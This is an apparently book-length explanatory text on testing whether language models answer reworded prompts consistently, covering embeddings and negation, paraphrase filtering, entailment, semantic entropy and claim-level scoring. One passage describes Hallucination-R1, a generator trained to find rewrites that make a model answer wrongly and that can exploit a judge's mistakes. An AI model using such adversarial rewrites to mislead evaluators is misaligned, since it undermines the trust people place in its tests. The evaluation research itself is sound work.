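### What embeddings do with negation

Embeddings capture the subject of a prompt well, so they can group texts by topic rather than stance. *Similarity Is Not Logic*, *The Sound of Absence* and other recent work suggest that adding "not" to a text changes its embedding only a little. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have high cosine similarity, and describes negation as a continuing problem for text encoders.

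More exact figures come from models that match text with sounds or images. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested two models that search for recordings from a written description. In both, a description with a negation was at least as close to the same description without it as to a true paraphrase, with normalised scores of 1.07 and 1.05 (above 1 means closer than the paraphrase). When the description excluded a sound, the models still tended to rank recordings that contained it higher. If prompts behaved like this, no distance cut-off could work, because any that accepted the paraphrase would also accept the version with the negation removed.

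The embedding does contain some trace of the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" in a model that matches text with images. The difference was 31% as long as an embedding, and it pointed in roughly the same direction for different concepts. If both embeddings are equally long, a gap of that size still leaves a cosine similarity of 0.95. A program trained to detect the negation might therefore recover information that a single similarity score doesn't show. The signal was modest, though, and scored 0.70 at ranking images correctly, where 0.5 is chance.

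*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* instead further trains the encoder on sets of three sentences written by a language model, to help it distinguish sentences with similar words but different meanings. Embedding models differ and keep changing, so testers should try theirs on their own material before relying on it. If it places "Should cities cap rents?" closer to the version with "never" than to the paraphrase about landlords, it is unsuitable for deciding which prompts should get the same answer. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of cosine cut-offs in agent systems, is named after this kind of failure.

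### Building a paraphrase set

A tester can avoid measuring distances between arbitrary prompts by using a paraphrase set, which means writing several versions of one request and discarding any that change its meaning.

Faghih and colleagues took questions from two factual collections, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. They had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each question several times. For some rewrites, they told the model to change the structure, such as the order of clauses, and for others to use a particular tone, such as formal or casual.

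The rewrites then had to pass these checks:

- A program counted the words that the rewrite shared with the original, divided by the length of the shorter text, and rejected anything at 0.8 or above as a near copy.
- GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as judge, said whether the two questions had the same meaning and could be answered the same way.
- A smaller model trained to recognise entailment checked that each question entailed the other, with a threshold of 0.75.

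In the rent example, the word count rejects the version with "never" because it contains all four words of the original. But "Should cities leave rents uncapped?" contains only three of the four, so it scores 0.75 and passes, and only the later checks can reject it.

Those checks depend on what "the same question" means. Questions aren't true or false, so entailment between them needs interpretation. On one natural reading, a question entails another if every complete answer to it also answers the other. By that standard, a question and its negation are equivalent, since anyone who can answer one can answer both. The judge's instructions exclude such pairs by requiring that the same answer fit both questions. Without this requirement, a tester could get paraphrase sets in which a consistent model should say yes to some prompts and no to others.

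The result also depends on which model writes the paraphrases. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on TruthfulQA. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and a separate score measured how much the wording varied.

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Judged equivalent | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.71% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.41% | 0.88 |
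| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.03% | 0.89 |
| Hallucination-R1-3B | 87.46% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.68% | 0.90 |

Qwen3-8B's rewrites kept the meaning largely because they changed very little, so a model tested on them would look more consistent than it is. Qwen2.5-3B varied the wording freely but lost the meaning in about a third of cases. The larger models varied the wording and kept the meaning, although DeepSeek-V3 graded its own rewrites.

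Yu and colleagues trained Hallucination-R1, a paraphrase generator, to find rewrites that make a model answer wrongly. On TruthfulQA questions that OpenAI's GPT-5 had answered correctly, a single rewrite caused an error 6.20% of the time, and at least one of five rewrites did 14.57% of the time. This kind of search reveals weaknesses but doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would encounter them. It can also exploit the judge's mistakes, because training rewards a rewrite that the judge calls equivalent and that gets a wrong answer, even if the rewrite changed the question in a way the judge missed.

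### How far to trust the set

Five annotators judged whether the two questions in each pair asked exactly the same thing. They agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of the pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K. The paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with one another, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement with the checks comes from bad paraphrases rather than careless or difficult judgements.

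An agreement rate of 92.4% can still leave many sets with at least one paraphrase that asks something different. The GSM8K sets contained 8.44 paraphrases on average. If 7.6% of paraphrases ask something different and these errors are independent, the chance that a set contains at least one is 1 − 0.924^8.44, or about 49%. The true share of sets with an error is probably lower, because errors are likely to cluster on questions that are hard to reword.

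How much this matters depends on the score. One score in the paper is the share of sets in which a model's answers received at least two different labels, such as correct and incorrect. A single bad paraphrase can cause such a conflict, and GPT-4.1 had conflicts in 15.05% of the GSM8K sets. Another score, the mismatch rate, is the share of questions where the label for the original wording differs from the most common label across all wordings. A single bad paraphrase can rarely change the most common label, and GPT-4.1's mismatch rate was only 3.09%.

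Across 13 models, rewording usually changed overall accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, but mismatch rates reached 23%. With Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, 23.12% of the questions had a mismatch, but the majority answers were as accurate overall as the original answers because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The models ran without random sampling, so random word choice doesn't explain the changes.

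To see whether loose paraphrases were responsible, Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with stricter filters that also required the approval of GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5. Agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rates changed as follows:

| Model under test | Original filter | With GPT-5.4-mini | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 2.67% | 1.98% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 2.18% | 1.35% |
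| GPT-3.5 | 12.70% | 11.56% | 12.77% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17.70% | 19.15% | 18.78% |

The paper's conclusion that its findings don't depend on the filter holds for the weaker models, but the GPT-5 filter removed between a third and a half of the mismatches for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. The counts are small (roughly 30 questions fell to 20 for GPT-4.1), and the stricter sets also contained fewer paraphrases. Still, faulty prompts may account for a larger share of the apparent inconsistency in better models. This also weakens the paper's claim that its rates are conservative lower bounds, because faulty paraphrases make a model look less consistent, even though narrow ones make it look more consistent.

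### Choosing a tolerance

A check that takes less work is to accept a paraphrase if its cosine similarity to the original exceeds a cut-off. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that show why a single cut-off fails. The paper studies conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers large enough to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The aim was to keep these sets stable when someone rewords the question.

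The average similarity between original prompts and their paraphrases ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. On HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a scene plausibly, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.59. A cut-off of 0.60 would therefore reject most of the HellaSwag paraphrases. A cut-off low enough to keep them would also accept MedMCQA paraphrases with similarity far below the usual level for that dataset, and these are the most likely to have lost the original meaning.

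Xin and his co-authors attribute the low HellaSwag scores to longer texts with more varied wording, and conclude that the paraphrases largely preserve the meaning. But they checked this only with similarity scores, so poor paraphrases could equally explain the low scores. The program that reworded the test questions kept only the first sentence ending in a question mark, which could discard much of a scene.

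Another of their results gives some evidence that rewording didn't change the correct answers. They set the threshold for including an answer using the original questions, then applied it to reworded ones. The share of answer sets containing the correct answer fell by 0.5 percentage points on HellaSwag and 1.1 on CosmosQA. The models also saw the answer choices, which may have made up for information lost in the rewording. The reworded HellaSwag questions were much less similar to the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.57 against 0.84 for CosmosQA, so in this comparison cosine similarity didn't predict how much rewording affected the results.

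A tester who still needs a cut-off can set it from examples. Ding and colleagues set their shared tolerance this way to limit gaps between predictions, and the same procedure works for prompts. The tester collects pairs of prompts that people have judged equivalent, measures the distance between the prompts in each pair with one embedding model that isn't under test, and sorts the distances. If there are 99 pairs and the tester uses the 90th smallest distance as the cut-off, a new equivalent pair from the same source will exceed it at most 10% of the time.

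This controls only how many good paraphrases the tester loses. To find out how many bad ones get in, the tester needs a second reference set of negations, narrowed questions and prompts with changed numbers. Suppose the tolerance is 0.35 and 70 of 100 such pairs lie below it. Lowering the tolerance would discard good paraphrases along with the bad, so it would be better to use a different distance. Ding and colleagues choose a separate tolerance for each dataset, which would suit HellaSwag. However, a tolerance of 0.35 on one dataset may then not mean the same as 0.35 on another.

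They also show that an error in the tolerance has a limited effect on their main score, which is the average amount by which gaps exceed the tolerance. Changing the tolerance by 0.02 changes the score by at most 0.02. If two models score 0.08 and 0.03 under a shared tolerance, giving each its own tolerance within 0.02 of the shared one can't reverse their order, because the scores differ by 0.05 and the combined shift is at most 0.04. If the scores differed by only 0.01, the order could reverse. The same limit applies when the prompt distance itself is the tolerance, as in the Lipschitz condition, where an error in that distance changes the excess by no more than the error.

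### Translations and conversations

Methods that count characters or words fail on translations. "Sollten Städte die Mieten deckeln?" is a fair German translation of "Should cities cap rents?", but the two have no words in common. An embedding model trained on both languages can place them close together, but the tester has to check that it does so equally well for each language. Otherwise the model being tested may seem less consistent in one language only because the prompt distances for that language are wrong.

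Even a good translation can add associations that the original prompt lacks. German readers may connect the question with the *Mietendeckel*, the Berlin rent cap that Germany's constitutional court struck down in 2021. A model that mentions the ruling only in German isn't necessarily inconsistent, though its facts and its position on the policy should still match across the two languages. Translating the German prompt back into English wouldn't reveal the difference, because the association would be lost. Someone who knows both languages and the local politics has to read both prompts.

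Length becomes a problem when comparing whole conversations. Six edits amount to 25% of the length of our 24-character question, but only 0.1% of a 6,000-character conversation. A single embedding of the whole conversation may also change very little when the user replaces "I'm a tenant" with "I'm a landlord" in one message out of twenty.

The tester can compare conversations message by message instead. The ERP distance that LipsLev uses inside a network would also work on a sequence of message embeddings. If every embedding has length 1, adding a message increases the distance by 1, even if the message is only "Thanks!" Replacing a question with its negation adds about 0.32 if the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The method accounts for the order of messages but still has the embedding model's weakness with negation.

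A conversation also includes the model's replies. If the tester rewords the user's first message, the model may answer differently, and by the third message the two conversations can be about different things. The tester can prevent this by inserting the same earlier replies into both conversations, so only the user's wording differs. Letting the model write new replies in each conversation is closer to ordinary use, but the distance between the later prompts then depends partly on the model under test.

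## Measuring how far apart two answers are

A tester writes the prompts and can discard bad ones, but the answers come from the model. It may answer one wording with a single word and another with a page, so the scoring method has to handle both. Suppose a model gives the first reply below to "Should cities cap rents?" and the second to the paraphrase about landlords. The third reply takes the opposing view, to check whether a method distinguishes agreement from disagreement.

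- the first reply: "Yes, cities should cap rents."
- the second reply: "Yes, a limit on what landlords charge is a good idea."
- the opposing reply: "No, cities should not cap rents."

If the tester cares about the position, the first two should be close together and the third far from both. The last column shows how many model runs it takes to compare 20 replies with one another.

| Method | First and second reply | First and opposing reply | Model runs for 20 replies |
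|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Different | Different | 0 |
| Shared words divided by total words | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Embedding similarity | Probably high | Probably high | 20 |
| Two-way entailment | Equivalent, if the model recognises the paraphrase | Contradiction | Up to 380 |
| Judge model | Same position | Opposite position | Up to 190 |

Exact match works when the model has to choose between A, B, C and D, but in free text it counts every change of wording as a disagreement. Word overlap wrongly rates the first reply as closer to the opposing reply than to the second. The first and second replies share only "yes" out of 14 different words, while the first and opposing replies share four out of seven.

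As with prompts, embeddings can be very similar for answers that contradict each other. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) paired correct answers to factual questions with versions that differed only in the key fact, such as Madrid instead of Paris as the capital of France. The average cosine similarity over 1,000 such pairs was 0.91. They also compared a language model's internal states on contradictory sentences with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital", and found an average similarity of 0.87.

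Entailment and judge models can detect both the agreement and the disagreement, but they are slower because they usually read replies in pairs. Twenty replies make 190 pairs, and an entailment model has to run on each pair in both directions. With a judge, the tester can specify what counts as a difference. For example, a judge should return "yes" when asked whether the first two replies take the same position on rent caps, but "no" when asked whether they give the same reasons, since the first gives none. A later section covers the mistakes judges make.

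No method can reliably compare replies without their questions, because a "yes" to a question and a "yes" to its negation look the same even though they contradict each other. The tester should attach each reply to its question before comparing them.

### How scoring can create inconsistency

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the inconsistency reported in earlier research comes from rigid scoring. They tested four small open models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, three with multiple-choice questions and three with open-ended ones.

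GPT-4o wrote 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions, the option labels and the way of asking for a response. The questions stayed the same. The models ran without random sampling, so chance did not affect their choice of words.

Hua and colleagues then scored the results with a rigid method and with a judge model. For multiple choice, the rigid method took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, whatever the model would have written. For stories, it counted the words the response shared with the correct answer. The judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the question, the correct answer and the response, and decided whether the response was right.

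On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template. The standard deviation was 0.28 under rigid scoring and 0.005 under the judge. The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17, but this must be a mistake, because 12 scores with that range have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. A range of 0.017 would be consistent with the reported standard deviation.

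The templates also affected how the models ranked. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under two templates, and averaged it over all pairs of templates. For each benchmark, they also had people mark one model's responses to 50 questions. The last column shows the share of questions that model got right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

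| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same result under all templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | Not available | 0.81 | 88% |

The first four rows use only four models each, so a single swap in the ranking changes the correlation considerably. Still, rigid scoring clearly exaggerated the instability. MATH is an exception because its scoring program recognises equivalent expressions, which suggests that the problem is crude rules rather than all rule-based scoring. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge made almost no difference on ARC-Challenge.

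Hua and colleagues go further than the last column of the table supports when they conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Across all six benchmarks, the human markers found the same result under every template for only 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template. On MATH, the models ranked in almost the same order under every template, but the result changed on 32% of the questions for the model that people checked.

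An average can hide such changes. Suppose a model takes a 100-question test and answers questions 1 to 80 correctly under one template and questions 11 to 90 under another. Its accuracy is 80% both times, but the result has changed for 20 questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* found this pattern when it reworded the questions themselves, and most of the instability in weaker models remained after strict filtering of the paraphrases. The two papers are therefore compatible, since better scoring can remove most of the swings in overall accuracy while answers to individual questions continue to change.

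The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* also had a correct answer to compare with, but a question about rent caps has none. Even when a correct answer exists, comparing with it can miss inconsistency. A model that answers Madrid under one template and Rome under another counts as stable if both answers are wrong. A consistency test therefore has to compare the answers with each other.

### Entailment in both directions

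In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced a way to compare two answers by checking whether each entails the other, and many researchers have since copied it. They used DeBERTa-large, a fairly small language model trained to classify sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither of the two). They put the question before each answer because "Paris" doesn't entail anything on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris."

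The method agreed with human labels on 92.7% of 300 samples from TriviaQA and about 95% of 300 samples from CoQA, both question-answering datasets. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 1.5 turned many answers into nonsense, which reduced the method's accuracy to 61%.

Hoche and colleagues report far worse results for the same kind of classifier. When they paired a short correct answer, such as "It is Paris", with a much wordier one that gave the same fact, the average equivalence score was 0.29. It was 0.27 when they paired a full sentence with a bare name. They chose these pairs to expose a weakness, whereas Kuhn and his co-authors labelled ordinary output, so both sets of figures can be right. A tester whose model replies briefly to one wording and at length to another should expect results closer to Hoche's.

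Extra content in one answer is a particular problem when comparing opinions. "Cities should cap rents and build more homes" entails "Cities should cap rents", but not the reverse. The two answers therefore fail a strict two-way entailment test, although both support rent caps.

If the tester instead accepted any two answers that don't contradict each other, an evasive reply such as "Economists have studied rent caps for decades" would count as consistent with both a yes and a no. It may be better to keep the strict test and apply it to a one-sentence summary of each answer's position, as long as somebody checks that the summaries are accurate.

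### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn and his co-authors developed the entailment test in order to estimate how uncertain a model is about a question. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes these steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, for example 10.
2. The first answer starts a group.
3. The entailment model compares the next answer with the first member of each existing group, in both directions.
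4. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
5. After the last answer, a program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
6. The program calculates the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of a group.

The entropy is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it grows as the probability spreads over more meanings. In an example from the paper, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If we count these as three different answers, the entropy is 0.94. If we group the first two, it is 0.33, which better reflects how sure the model is.

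Comparing each answer only with the first member of each group saves time. If 20 answers fall into two groups, the method needs at most 37 comparisons instead of 190. Farquhar and others built on this method in a 2024 *Nature* paper on detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They reasoned that a model that invents an answer will often invent a different one next time.

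Semantic entropy describes the answers to one prompt, so it isn't a distance between the answers to two prompts. A model that always says yes to the question about rent caps and always says no to its paraphrase has zero entropy on both. To test consistency, the tester can pool the answers to both prompts, group them by meaning, and find the share of each prompt's answers in each group. The total variation distance between the two sets of shares is 1 in this example, the largest possible value.

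### When equivalence isn't transitive

Steps 3 and 4 assume that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if one answer is equivalent to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is also equivalent to the third. Without transitivity, comparing a new answer with just one member of a group doesn't show whether it is equivalent to the others.

True sameness of meaning is transitive, but the verdicts of an entailment model needn't be. Consider these replies about rent caps:

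- firm: "Yes, cities should cap rents."
- hedged: "Yes, cities should probably cap rents in some form."
- weak: "Some form of rent cap might help in some cities."

A lenient model might accept the firm and hedged replies as equivalent, and also the hedged and weak ones, but reject the firm and weak ones. Suppose a tester collects ten answers to each prompt and finds the following:

| Reply | To the question | To the paraphrase |
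|---|---|---|
| Firm | 5 | 4 |
| Hedged | 4 | 1 |
| Weak | 1 | 5 |

If a firm reply comes first in the list, the hedged replies join it and the weak ones form their own group. The answers to the question then split 9 to 1 between the two groups and the answers to the paraphrase split 5 to 5, so the total variation distance is 0.40. If a weak reply comes first, the hedged replies join that group instead. The splits become 5 to 5 and 4 to 6, and the distance is 0.10. If a hedged reply comes first, all the other replies join it and the distance is zero. The answers and the verdicts on each pair are the same in all three cases.

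Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups might depend on the order in which answers are compared. They say this caused no noticeable problem because, when they inspected the output, it was usually clear whether two answers were equivalent. This is plausible for short factual answers, since "Paris" and "London" are clearly different answers. The problem is probably more common with opinions, which can differ by degrees.

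*Propaganda AI* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to check entailment and starts each group from an ungrouped answer. In the algorithm as printed, an answer already placed in one group can also be moved to a later one. This can produce different groups from Kuhn's method even when the entailment verdicts are the same.

*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) offers spectral clustering as a remedy, which uses the verdicts on all the pairs at once instead of going through the list in order. This can correct a few mistaken verdicts, because the rest outweigh them. It helps less with the rent replies, where each verdict is defensible but the replies differ only gradually. To check whether order affects the result, the tester can regroup the answers several times in shuffled order and see whether the distance changes. The tester can also define the groups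 in advance, for example as firm support, qualified support, opposition and no position, but someone must then decide where qualified support begins.

### A general score for open-ended answers

An early attempt to measure the consistency of open-ended answers in general was *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023). It starts from an earlier definition by Elazar and others, the share of answer pairs that match exactly, and replaces the exact match with any score s of how similar two answers are in meaning:

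consistency = the average of s(a, b) over all pairs of different answers a and b.

Suppose a model answers four paraphrases of a question about rent caps with three differently worded yeses and one no. None of the six pairs of answers match exactly, so the exact-match score is zero. If each pair instead scores 1 when both answers take the same position and 0 otherwise, three of the six pairs match and the average score is 0.50. Raj and his co-authors also tried grouping the answers and calculating the entropy of the groups, where a lower value means more consistency.

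They tested their scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with four paraphrases of each question. The models first answered at length and then reduced each answer to a word or two, and a second model compared the short versions. Reducing the answers avoids the problem with length, but it discards everything but the main point and relies on the model under test to summarise its own answers correctly.

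OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 53.9 out of 100 for consistency across the paraphrases, while the smallest model, OPT-125M, scored 4.1. The paper reports that these scores matched human judgements better than word overlap did. The judgements came from three volunteers who labelled answers to 100 questions. It also reports no apparent correlation between consistency and accuracy.

The models are now obsolete, but the general form of the score is still used. Hoche and colleagues describe later methods in much the same way, as a comparison of pairs followed by a rule for summarising the results. The comparison has changed most, and researchers now often use a capable language model or an embedding model trained for the purpose.

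The choice among the standard methods may not matter much. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared how a language model, an entailment classifier and an embedding model grouped answers with how people grouped them, and none of the three was best on every measure. Hoche and his co-authors think such results arise because all the standard methods are unsuitable, and they trained a replacement.

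One embedding model for comparing answers reads the question together with the answer. To produce its training data, Llama-3.1-8B answered factual questions many times, and a judge model marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Training then pulled the embeddings of two correct answers to the same question together and pushed the embedding of an incorrect one away. Since all three answers are on the same topic, the embedding model has to learn which words state the fact.

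Hoche and his co-authors tested whether disagreement among a model's answers predicts that the model is wrong. On six other models and six datasets, they replaced only the comparison step in existing methods, which improved the result in 120 of 126 cases. The best version ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 76% of the time on average, compared with 68% for the best existing method and 50% for guessing. Comparing 20 answers took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds, about a thirtieth of the time two-way entailment took.

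This is good evidence for short factual answers, though it doesn't directly measure how often the new model agrees with people about which answers are equivalent. The training method also has no obvious use for questions about rent caps, because nobody can mark the answers as correct. To build a similar model for political positions, a tester would need people to say which answers take the same side.

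### Splitting long answers into claims

An essay about rent caps contains many statements, and a single verdict on the whole essay can't show which of them changed. The tester can split each answer into separate claims and check each one against the other answer. Take two answers with six claims each:

| Subject of the claim | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rents and wages | Rents have risen faster | Rents have risen faster |
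| Current tenants | Caps protect them | Caps protect them |
| New building | Caps can discourage it | Caps can discourage it |
| Design of the cap | It affects the outcome | It affects the outcome |
| Whether to cap rents | Cities should | Cities should not |
| Other policies | Build public housing | Subsidise poorer tenants |

The answers share four of their six claims. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, use a formula for such cases in their method FiSCo:

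similarity = (αE + βN + γC) / (E + N + C).

The program counts the claims in both answers. E is the number of claims that the other answer entails, N is the number it neither entails nor contradicts, and C is the number it contradicts. Their weights are α, β and γ, which are 1, 0 and 0 by default. Here E is 8, because each answer has four claims that the other supports. The two claims about whether to cap rents contradict each other, so C is 2, and the two about other policies are neutral, so N is 2. The similarity is 8/12, or 0.67.

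If we counted each shared claim once and divided by the number of distinct claims, we would get 4/8, or 0.50, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. The score also depends on how finely a program splits the text into claims. If it split one of the shared claims in two in both answers, the FiSCo score would rise to 10/14, or 0.71, even though the answers had not changed.

More seriously, the score weights every claim equally. The two answers in the table disagree about whether cities should cap rents, which is what the user asked. Two answers that both supported a cap but differed on wages and other policies would also share four of six claims and score 0.67.

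The default gives neutral and contradicted claims the same value, so it doesn't distinguish an omission from a conflict either. Setting β to 0.5 would raise the score in the example to 0.75, and replacing the contradiction with two unrelated claims would raise it further, to 0.83. A tester interested in political positions should report the verdict on the main question separately.

### How FiSCo performs

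Xu and his co-authors built FiSCo to test whether a model treats groups of people differently. They wrote prompts that ask for advice or describe someone at work, and varied only the name or the age. For each prompt, FiSCo collects several responses per group, and Llama 3.1 70B splits the responses into claims and labels each claim. FiSCo then tests whether responses to different groups are less alike than responses within the same group, so that ordinary variation between runs doesn't count as bias.

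To check FiSCo's similarity score, annotators read 383 sets of three responses and said which of two was closer in meaning to the third. FiSCo agreed with them 80% of the time, compared with 77% for SimCSE, an embedding method, and 61% for counting words. The paper calls FiSCo's lead statistically significant, but its significance test names SentenceT5 as the runner-up, even though SentenceT5 agreed with annotators only 75% of the time, less often than SimCSE.

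The lead was larger on artificial data, at 91% against 83%. Xu and his co-authors made those pairs by deleting, adding and changing individual claims, so the data suited a method that works claim by claim.

When FiSCo was applied to nine models, all of them now old, the share of prompts with a significant difference ranged from 5% for Claude 3 Sonnet on gender to 37% for Mistral 7B on race. At the significance level of 0.05, about 5% of prompts should show a difference by chance even if a model treats the groups alike, so the result for Claude 3 Sonnet on gender is not evidence of bias.

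The other percentages may also be too high. With ten responses per group, FiSCo makes 190 comparisons from 20 responses, so each response appears in 19 of them. The statistical test treats the comparisons as independent even though they aren't, which can make differences look more certain than they are. Some real differences are also fair, since a 28-year-old and a 60-year-old may need different career advice.

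Claim matching also requires a lot of computation. If each response contained six claims and the program checked them one at a time, those 190 comparisons would take 2,280 checks for a single prompt.

### Comparing facts across personas

In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model gives different facts to different people. They gave 19 models descriptions of 100 invented users, based on US census data. Each user asked each model for five facts, with sources, about each of 15 topics, for a total of 28,500 queries. For each model and topic, they compared the responses to every pair of users and averaged the results.

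Grok-3 had the highest overall score, 0.9065, and Mixtral-8x7B the lowest, 0.7896. Banyas and colleagues use the mean, 0.8656, as the benchmark's pass mark. Topic averages ranged from 0.7865 for the job market to 0.8953 for G7 leaders.

They call this factual consistency, but their score of 0.87 is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the responses, which doesn't compare individual claims. Hoche and his co-authors found an average similarity of 0.91 between answers that contradicted each other on the key fact. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the embedding models may differ, but a score of 0.87 doesn't establish that users received the same facts.

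A low score doesn't establish that the facts conflict. There are only seven G7 leaders, while a model could choose its five facts about the job market from thousands of true ones. Banyas and colleagues suggest that the job market scores low because it is complex and changes quickly, but the number of facts to choose from could explain the gap just as well. Abortion, which is as contested as any topic on the list, ranked in the middle.

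In one case, the researchers read the responses. One user received a response from Gemma-3-4B stating that older workers' participation in the labour force was rising steadily, while another received one stating that it had fallen sharply during the pandemic and had been recovering since. The researchers treat these as competing accounts, though both could be roughly true of different periods. Deciding whether they conflict requires comparing the two claims, which the cosine score can't do.

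The experiment also lacks a baseline. Banyas and his co-authors left the models at their default temperature and don't report how similar two responses to the same user are. If that similarity were also about 0.87, the user descriptions would have had no effect. FiSCo's comparison within groups is meant to rule this out.

Error messages recorded as responses distort some of the lowest scores, which partly measure how much an error message resembles a list of facts. On the first attempt, 1,111 queries got no valid response, and 78.7% of these were about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. After further attempts, Banyas and colleagues left out the 108 that still had none, but some error messages evidently stayed in the data. DeepSeek's V3 model scored 0.6793 on that conflict with 13 error messages among its responses. Mixtral-8x7B had many more error messages on US crime statistics, where it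 scored 0.5500, the lowest result in the study.

Leaving out missing responses can hide a serious inconsistency. If a model answered a question about the conflict for some users but refused to answer it for others, the score would not reflect the difference. A tester should record refusals as a separate kind of answer and count technical failures separately.

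## Separating a real change from random variation

Any test of a model that picks its words partly by chance needs a baseline for how much two answers to the same prompt differ, which Banyas and his co-authors lacked. In the invented figures for the rent question, the model answers yes 60% of the time, answers no 25% of the time and declines 15% of the time. Two answers to the same question therefore take different positions 55.5% of the time, while an answer to the question and an answer to its paraphrase differ 67% of the time. A single disagreement is weak evidence that the wording matters, even though the wording has a large effect in this example.

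To compare the two output distributions, the tester can use the probability of each option if the model provides it. Otherwise, the tester has to run each prompt many times and count the answers, and these counts vary by chance. For example, if a model is equally likely to answer yes or no to both prompts, and the tester collects ten answers to each, the total variation distance between the two sets of answers will average about 0.18, although the true distance is zero.

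### Distances for answers with fixed options

Suppose one wording of a prompt produces 80% yes and 20% no answers, and another produces 60% yes and 40% no. The total variation distance between them is (0.20 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.20. If someone is shown a single answer that is equally likely to have come from either wording, they can guess which one produced it with at most 60% accuracy, which is 50% plus half the distance.

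The Jensen-Shannon divergence is another common choice. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, M, which here is 70% yes and 30% no:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

where p, q and m are the probabilities that P, Q and M give to an option. The two sums are about 0.037 and 0.033, so the divergence is about 0.035 bits. This is the average amount of information that one answer gives about which prompt it came from. The divergence runs from 0 to 1, like total variation, but it shrinks faster for small changes. Halving the gap between the two wordings halves the total variation distance but cuts the divergence to about a quarter. The divergence also breaks the triangle inequality, although its square root, here 0.19, is a metric.

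Neither measure accounts for the order of the options. For answers on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, the tester may prefer the Wasserstein distance, which does. To calculate it, multiply each amount of probability moved by the number of steps it moves, and add up the products. The distance is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. The table shows two cases where the model always gives one answer to the first prompt and always gives another to the second.

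| Change in the answer | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| From support to neutral | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From strong support to strong opposition | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The Wasserstein distance assumes that every step on a stance scale is the same size, and a refusal has no place on the scale.

### How consistent models were in 2024

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how steadily models answer questions about values. They looked at four kinds of consistency:

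- across paraphrases of one question;
- across different questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal;
- between a multiple-choice answer and a paragraph of arguments about the same question;
- across English, Chinese, German and Japanese versions of one question.

GPT-4 wrote the topics, questions, paraphrases and translations. The dataset has about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, counting every paraphrase and translation. Without the translations, there are 3,793 questions, made up of about 760 distinct questions in five wordings each. For the multiple-choice questions, Moore and colleagues read the probability of each option directly from the model, so they didn't need to sample repeatedly.

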